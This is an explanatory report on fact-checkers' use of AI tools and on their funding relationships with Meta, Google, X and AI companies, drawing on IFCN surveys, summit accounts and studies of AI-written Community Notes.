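*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI note writer on the platform. Users rated 13.07% of its notes helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes, but the AI still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, because a minority of very successful writers raise the human average. The AI was also at a disadvantage because it submitted notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. Users rated about 1% of its notes unhelpful, compared with about 4% of human notes. The models available in late 2026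 are probably better.

Later results from X are consistent with this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the number of helpful notes shown, mostly on posts for which no human had proposed one. Human notes still did well on fast-moving topics and those that required nuanced awareness, where Dudfield's argument would predict an advantage for humans. X has also tried combining the two in collaborative notes, which an AI model drafts and then revises after people rate the draft and suggest changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

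A helpful rating does not establish that a note is accurate, and a short note takes less work than a full investigation. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) saw AI note writers as a supplement to their work, not a replacement. They have a professional interest in that conclusion, though it is consistent with the results from X.

Full Fact's 2026 chatbot tests support Dudfield better, because the chatbots did much better once a person had done the checking and put it online. Overall, the evidence suggests that Dudfield's claim was too broad, since AI can now check some claims from existing records, but that it still holds where someone has to obtain new evidence. Nobody seems to have independently measured how many fact checks require new evidence.

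### Do curated databases stop hallucinations?

In Sarajevo, Rakesh Dubbudu, Factly's chief executive, advised fact-checkers to make knowledge tasks safer by building chatbots on material they had chosen themselves, starting with their own articles. He said that limiting Factly's system to government press releases had largely solved hallucination, and that with chatbots built on a newsroom's own archive there was "no question of hallucination".

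A chatbot can make mistakes even when it draws only on a news organisation's own archive. Rappler, in the Philippines, built one called Rai. When Gemma Mendoza, who leads Rappler's digital services, tested it, Rai wrongly described her as a widow because the model had combined two people with overlapping names. Her team improved the way Rai distinguishes between people, added clearer links to its sources and restricted it to answering only when its confidence was high. In September 2025 Mendoza was still limiting Rai to a single chat room and reviewing every response.

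These systems first search the archive for relevant passages, then give them to a language model, which writes an answer. The search can return the wrong passages, or the model can misread the right ones or combine them incorrectly. The model can also add something that none of the passages contain, as the Vectara results show. Even an answer that accurately reflects its sources will be wrong if a source is wrong, which is a particular danger with government press releases.

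Dubbudu's weaker claim is still plausible. A curated database removes many bad sources and makes the remaining errors easier to trace. The Stanford study of PolitiFact claims also found that models did better with curated evidence. But Factly has not published an error rate for its press-release chatbot, so it's hard to tell how much of the "largely solved" problem remains.

### What the surveys show

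More than half of surveyed organisations used generative AI for early research in 2023, according to IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2023* (2024). The table compares the next two years, using IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) and its successor. Each survey had 141 respondents, though not all answered every question.

| Survey item | 2024 | 2025 | Difference between the surveys |
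|---|---|---|---|
| AI built into workflows | 30% | 53.3% | The 2025 report gives a separate figure for testing without adoption (27.7%) |
| No use of AI | 20% | 5.1% | The 2025 list of uses added translation |
| AI used for research | 53.6% | 77.4% | "Preliminary research" became "research or information gathering" |
| Formal AI guidelines | 32% | 50.4% | The 2024 report refers to chatbots, the 2025 report to AI tools |
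| AI expected to take the lead within three years | 12.9% | 5.8% | The 2024 answers add up to about 110% |
| Tells readers about significant AI use | 16.5% | 40% | "Writing" fact checks became "producing" them |
| Does not tell readers | 5.8% | 4.6% | Same change |

The growth in use is too large for changes in wording to explain all of it. The fall in the share expecting AI to take the lead is less certain, because organisations could apparently choose more than one answer in 2024 (the total was about 110%), which may have inflated that year's figure. Most organisations expected AI to play a supporting role in both years (66.9% in 2024 and 73% in 2025).

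Many organisations said the question about disclosing significant AI use did not apply to them. Among those that answered yes or no, the share disclosing rose from about 74% to about 90%. Nearly all of the increase came from more organisations saying that they disclose, since the number that said they did not tell readers barely changed, from about eight to six.

These answers depend on what each organisation considers significant. In 2025, 51.5% said the question did not apply, although 77.4% used AI for research. Many evidently don't think readers need to know that they used AI to find information. They also have a reason to count few uses as significant. Alex Mahadevan, director of Poynter's media literacy project MediaWise, told an IFCN webinar that audiences often trust content less when a newsroom discloses AI use.

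The most common barrier to using AI in 2025 was ethical or editorial concern, which 54% of organisations cited, up from 48.5% the year before. That increase may not be real, because the 2024 figure counts the 12.7% of respondents who said they had not considered using AI, and without them it would be about 56%. Cost came next in 2025, at 48.9%, followed by a shortage of reliable tools at 44.5% and poor support for languages other than English at 36.5%. The share citing a lack of technical expertise fell from 41% to 35%, perhaps because ready-made tools now require less of it.

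AI tools keep costing money after they are built. Dudfield has urged funders to support long-term teams instead of one-off projects, because organisations too often launch a tool and then neglect its upkeep. Having AI tools did not keep Logically in business. It showed them at the Seoul summit but went into administration in 2025 after losing its IFCN certification. A new company, Kreatur, acquired Logically's key assets and planned to keep more than 40 jobs.

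### Interviews, guidelines and the Code

Independent interview studies are broadly consistent with the surveys and give more detail on how fact-checkers work. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024) draws on interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations on six continents. The uses interviewees envisioned included checking the quality of edited articles, analysing trends and teaching the public about information. Their concerns included opaque models, limited resources and uncertain policy.

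Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations for *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*. Some typed questions into a chatbot, while others had built their own systems or offered chatbots to the public. The fact-checkers consistently described AI as an assistant in work led by people. They also reported hallucinations, uneven performance across languages and difficulty tracing answers to their sources. The difficulty with tracing sources is a particular problem for IFCN signatories, who must enable readers to repeat their work.

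Cazzamatta and her colleagues compared what fact-checkers said in interviews with the written guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations and found no basic conflict. The guidelines call for human oversight and openness about AI, and many prohibit automated content production. This agreement shows that fact-checkers know the rules, but observing them at work would better test whether they follow the rules under deadline pressure.

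In the 2023 survey, 98% of organisations supported an IFCN-led effort to recommend guidelines for chatbots, and only 16% had their own. Two years later the IFCN was still asking signatories how an updated Code of Principles should approach AI, and it put the question on the agenda of an online town hall in October 2025. No amendment on AI appears to have followed. The EFCSN requires applicants for its database grants to publish at least four "human-authored" fact checks a month. The IFCN's Code has no equivalent requirement, so a signatory could publish a fact check written entirely by AI if it met the ordinary standards on sources, corrections and fairness.

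## Statements and dealings with platforms and AI companies

Social media companies have been among fact-checkers' main customers. They pay fact-checkers to review posts and have sponsored GlobalFact, although their platforms carry many of the falsehoods that fact-checkers deal with. In the IFCN's survey for 2025, 78.1% of organisations named Meta's platforms as a common source of false or misleading content. AI companies can copy published fact checks from the web and rarely pay for them. Between 2023 and 2026, funding from social media companies became less dependable, and few AI companies provided money to replace it.

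The largest of these arrangements is Meta's fact-checking programme. Independent organisations rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. When they rate a post false, Meta labels it, adds a link to the fact check and shows it to fewer people. Meta pays each organisation based on how much checking it does, according to Full Fact's *Funding*, the charity's public list of its income. In *2025 census*, Ryan (2025) counted nearly 160 participating projects in early 2025, about a third of all active fact-checking projects.

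### From Seoul to Sarajevo

A session at the Seoul summit covered who was stealing fact-checkers' data and how fact-checkers could respond. Clara Jiménez Cruz, who runs the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, raised the problem. The panel proposed that fact-checkers become data providers and jointly sell their datasets for uses such as AI training. Andrew Dudfield, then Full Fact's interim chief executive, put more weight on giving people open access to accurate information wherever they needed it. These aims are in tension because an organisation that gives its work to everyone has less to sell.

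In another Seoul session, Kaitlin McCulley, who managed Meta's partnerships with fact-checkers, said the company remained dedicated to fact-checking despite recent staff cuts. Meta also asked fact-checkers to point out gaps in how it dealt with AI-generated content, Logically Facts reported. Meta kept its commitment to fact-checking in the United States for about a year and a half.

Holan opened the Sarajevo summit by thanking TikTok, Google and Meta. Within an hour Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who founded Rappler, told the companies from the same stage that they had funded fact-checking to avoid doing it themselves. "We're frenemies," she said. Other speakers criticised the companies beside a large screen displaying thanks for their sponsorship, according to Poynter (2024). Still, many fact-checkers depended heavily on the companies' money. Platforms had supplied 85% of the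 previous year's revenue at Polígrafo, in Portugal, and supplied about 70% at Factly.

TikTok and Meta sent representatives to answer questions. Mariam Tsitsikashvili, of FactCheck Georgia, told TikTok that its planned meetings with Georgian civil society groups came too late, because falsehoods about a "foreign agent" bill had already spread on the app and the bill was now law. Ana Brakus, of Croatia's Faktograf, challenged Meta's rule that fact-checkers may not rate private content, pointing out that some closed groups have tens of thousands of members. Tom Bonsundy-O'Bryan, who led Meta's misinformation policy in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, defended the rule on privacy grounds.

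Moderators also asked whether AI would replace fact-checkers. Bonsundy-O'Bryan said Meta used AI to find posts that might be false, but deciding whether they were false remained a "human job". TikTok's representatives would not guarantee that humans would always make the final decision on a post. Meta's assurance did little for its American partners, because just over six months later the company decided to replace them with its own users.

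YouTube sent nobody to take questions at the Sarajevo summit. More than 80 fact-checking organisations had written to the company two years earlier, asking it to add context to misleading videos and act more firmly against repeat offenders. Speakers at the summit said it had largely failed to meet these demands.

### The Sarajevo statement

On June 25, 2024, the IFCN released a statement for the summit, supported by 130 signatories of its Code. The IFCN and the signatories were responding to critics who called fact-checkers censors, and to the lawsuits, threats and harassment that often accompanied the charge. In Brazil, for example, the director of Aos Fatos faced a personal criminal complaint over the organisation's reporting. Poynter (2024) says the 130 organisations are in 80 countries but that the whole network has more than 140 organisations in 65 countries, so at least one of the country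 counts is wrong or out of date.

The signatories' central argument was "Censorship removes information. Fact-checking adds it." A fact check leaves the original claim available and gives people evidence to judge it. The signatories therefore opposed removing a claim solely because it is false, although they accepted that platforms may remove some information that causes actual harm. They also wrote that false claims should not be "rewarded with popularity or virality".

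Critics object that a fact-checker's rating can reduce a post's audience. A post rated false on Facebook stays online, but its author may see little difference between losing most of their readers and having the post removed. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, replied that fact-checkers don't take posts down and that the labels add friction that makes people stop and think (Tobitt, 2026). In Rio, Holan said that propagandists and governments had used free-speech claims to attack fact-checkers, and that platforms had used those attacks to justify their retreat (International Fact-Checking Network, 2025).

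Researchers led from Sciences Po, a university in Paris, have studied the effects of the ratings. One of them worked as a fact-checker at the news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and collected data on 944 false or misleading stories. The team compared stories that AFP checked with similar ones it did not, often because it lacked time or firm evidence. Fact-checking reduced a story's reach, and part of the fall may have come from users' behaviour rather than Meta's penalties, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. This partly supports Frankel, since nobody is censored when readers decide not to share a post. However, AFP did not choose which stories to check at random, and those it could not settle may spread differently from those it could.

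Meta alone decides how far to cut a post's reach and has not disclosed the exact mechanism, but fact-checkers know that a "false" rating reduces reach. Their argument works for fact checks themselves but is incomplete as a defence of Meta's programme, which both adds information and limits distribution. The line about virality suggests that the signatories wanted both.

The Sarajevo statement is about free expression. Only one sentence is about AI, on its potential to spread false information and the need for accuracy. The IFCN does not appear to have issued a separate declaration on AI.

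The closest equivalent came from LatamChequea, a network of fact-checking organisations in 21 Latin American countries, which met in Rio the day before the 2025 summit. LatamChequea called on AI companies to train their models ethically, build in ways to ensure accuracy and work with expert fact-checkers. It also urged Meta to reverse its US decision, asked platforms for more access to data, and told governments to repeal laws that criminalise international funding. The demands on AI companies are too general to test whether a company has met them. They also leave out consent and payment for fact-checkers' data, which speakers debated at the summit that week.

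### The end of Meta's US programme

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and adopt Community Notes, as X had done. He said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and destroyed more trust than they created, but he gave no evidence. Holan, writing for Poynter (2025), said Meta appeared to be deferring to the Trump administration's hostility to fact-checking.

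Weeks after Meta's announcement, 29% of organisations that answered an IFCN question about its likely effects expected to cut staff, and 8% thought they might have to close. In the next survey, 38% reported staff cuts during 2025. Both Meta's decision and the end of much of the US government's foreign aid for media contributed to the cuts. Some American outlets continued without Meta's money, including the conservative Dispatch. The Daily Caller, also conservative, stopped updating its fact-checking site in April 2025.

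Indicator found that Meta renewed many contracts outside the United States until the end of 2026, often for much less money. A speaker quoted in ISOJ's *Panel Fact Checking in Journalism During Times of Platform enabled Mis Disinformation* (2025) said the programme was worth €20 million a year to European fact-checkers, and predicted that ending it would eliminate 250 jobs and close 12 organisations. Meta had also been the main source of revenue for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, according to Francisco (2026) in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*.

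The IFCN's surveys put Meta's average share of revenue at 45.5% in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. The averages for all sources add up to about 172% in 2024 and 128% in 2025, so these figures are not shares of the field's total income. The IFCN may have averaged some sources only across organisations that received money from them. It is safer to compare the ranges that organisations chose when asked how much they relied on Meta. Among those with Meta income in 2024, about half got at least 50% of their revenue from the company. In 2025, 38% of those answering got more than half from it. Dependence probably fell, but this may be partly because Meta paid less rather than because organisations found new customers.

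The remaining contracts looked less secure by September 2026, when Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Fact-checking there officially continues for now, according to Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026), but Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta had suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked the company not to replace fact-checking with notes (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

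Some evidence suggests that notes would miss many of the false posts that fact-checkers catch. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Mantzarlis helped launch Meta's programme when he directed the IFCN, so he is not a neutral observer. His figure also leaves out any false posts that users caught and the fact-checkers missed.

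Pressure from regulators may do more than appeals from fact-checkers to keep the programme going. In August 2026, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check misinformation about the border at Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, after a surge there left nearly 100 people dead. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies agreed under pressure from the EU.

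### Google's retreat

Google gave fact-checkers free tools as well as money. In Seoul it demonstrated a new image search for Fact Check Explorer, its search engine for published fact checks. It also highlighted fact checks in ordinary search results by showing the claim and the verdict. To do this it used ClaimReview, a short piece of code that fact-checkers had been adding since 2015 to identify both for search engines. People in the EU saw fact checks more than 120 million times in six months of 2024, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025).

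In June 2025, Google announced it would drop these displays along with six others, such as vehicle listings. Google (2025) wrote that people did not commonly use them and that they no longer added significant value. A spokesperson told the IFCN that the change was a "minor cleanup" and that tests had shown no effect on traffic to the pages. The claim about traffic could be true even with 120 million views, because Google handles so many searches. But traffic is a poor measure of what the displays did, since people who saw the verdict in the results had less need to click. Jiménez Cruz complained that Google had neither warned nor consulted fact-checkers, who had provided their work for free.

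Three months later, Full Fact examined how its articles appeared in Google's results. In 10–15% of searches, the text Google displayed suggested that Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion, according to *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here's how* (2025). For example, under Full Fact's article on the size of a London rally, Google displayed an out-of-context passage about an Iraq war protest. Full Fact described its survey as small and gave no rate from before the change, so it is not clear that dropping ClaimReview caused the problem. Google said it uses such errors to improve its results.

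ClaimReview survives because it is an open standard that any company can use. Bill Adair, of Duke University, has urged fact-checkers to keep adding the code in the hope that AI search tools will draw on it. Some already use it to provide cues to chatbots.

Google also withdrew funding. UTS (2025) reported that by the end of July 2025 Google had decided to stop supporting Australia's AAP FactCheck. In October, Full Fact (2025) said it had lost Google support worth more than £1 million the year before, over a third of its income. It suspected that Google wanted to please the US administration but offered no direct evidence. Full Fact then cut 11 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, and Frankel said it was probably publishing fewer fact checks.

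Full Fact's accounts for 2025 did not show the full loss. Its income rose slightly to £3.05 million, which still included about £360,000 from Google and £342,712 from Meta for fact-checking. A US foundation has since given £400,000 for the first year of the AI Trust Benchmark, so testing AI companies' products has become a source of income.

In the survey for 2025, 18.2% of organisations said they had lost an agreement with a technology platform that year. Holan attributed the platforms' absence from Vilnius to a political shift (Poynter, 2026).

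### Selling fact checks to AI companies

Speakers at the Rio summit again discussed selling data, an idea raised at the Seoul summit. Jiménez Cruz said Maldita had already sold and licensed some of its data. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, saw a market because AI companies want their models to get better at recognising facts and deception. Marie Bohner, who works on development and partnerships at AFP, objected that fact-checkers' data is sometimes used without their knowledge or consent.

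Few organisations in the IFCN's surveys had agreements with AI companies. The share fell from 5% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025, or from about seven organisations to four, which is too small a change to establish a trend.

| Survey item | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Has a formal agreement with an AI company | 5% | 2.9% |
| Does not block AI crawlers | 56% | 62.8% |
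| Blocks AI crawlers | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| Is unsure about AI crawlers | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| Requires permission or payment for reuse | 20.6% | 24.8% |
| Has no paywall | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Free access weakens fact-checkers' bargaining position, because a developer that can copy an archive at no cost has little reason to pay for it. Blocking crawlers would only partly help. Websites usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may copy which pages, but a crawler can ignore it. Blocking also can't remove articles from a model already trained on them. Fact-checkers could still charge for things that are harder to copy, such as consistently labelled data, immediate access to new checks or time spent testing a model.

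Some fact-checkers accept free copying because they want accurate information to spread. In the survey for 2024, 79% of organisations said they published public-interest journalism and wanted people to share it widely (IFCN). Chatbots may also rely more on unreliable sites if reliable ones block crawlers. The chatbots' corrections in Full Fact's tests suggest that open access can do some good.

Fact-checkers lose more from this openness when search engines show AI summaries. A traditional search engine copies pages but sends readers to them, whereas a summary can answer the question on the results page. The fact-checker then loses a visitor who might have donated. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of American adults said they had at least sometimes come across such summaries, though only 6% of those people trusted them a lot. In Vilnius, Holan complained about AI summaries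 but gave no figures for the damage. In the survey for 2025, 62% of organisations reported a larger audience, which may reflect the popularity of their short videos more than visits to their websites.

AFP's deal with the French AI company Mistral is one of the few named examples of a content sale. In January 2025, Mistral announced that its chatbot, Le Chat, would draw on AFP's newswire, which carries 2,300 stories a day in six languages. Few fact-checking organisations could offer that much content. Mistral AI's *Purr-fectly informed* (2025) presents the deal as a way to ground answers in reliable information and does not mention fact checks. AFP (2025) welcomed it as a way to earn money from customers outside the media.

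Even AFP has struggled to find buyers for its content. Its chief executive, Fabrice Fries, said in June 2025 that the agency had overestimated its ability to make big technology companies pay, and that political change in the United States had left those companies feeling no pressure to respect copyright (Taipei Times, 2025).

Le Chat still repeated false claims after the AFP deal. When NewsGuard tested it in French in 2026, it did so in 17 of 30 answers, including one of ten answers to neutral questions and nine of ten answers to malicious prompts. No major AI company appears to have published a detailed account of how it uses fact checks, which makes it hard for the organizations selling them to judge what they are worth.

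Peter Erdelyi, of the Center for Sustainable Media, advised fact-checkers in Vilnius to look for other customers. They could, for example, monitor misinformation for insurers or train clinic staff. These services avoid the problem of free copying because customers pay for something that is not on the public website. Jacobson reported that only two or three of the 20 organisations Erdelyi had studied relied on donations alone.

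Selling data jointly, as the Seoul panel suggested, might also help small organisations. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *How AI is harming public interest media's sustainability* reports that larger outlets have an advantage in licensing negotiations. Integrity Base, the EFCSN's planned database, could make a joint licence easier to offer, because it will pool fact checks in one format while members keep their own data. The EFCSN does not appear to have announced a plan to sell access.

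Britain's competition regulator has required Google to explain how it uses publishers' content in AI features, and to credit and link to the original sites. It is still unclear how to calculate payment. Google aims to support a shared robots.txt setting by 2027 that would let a website state its preferences on AI training to several developers at once (Releasebot, *Google Search Updates & Release Notes*). That would make it easier for fact-checkers to refuse AI training, but only developers that choose to participate would receive the instruction.
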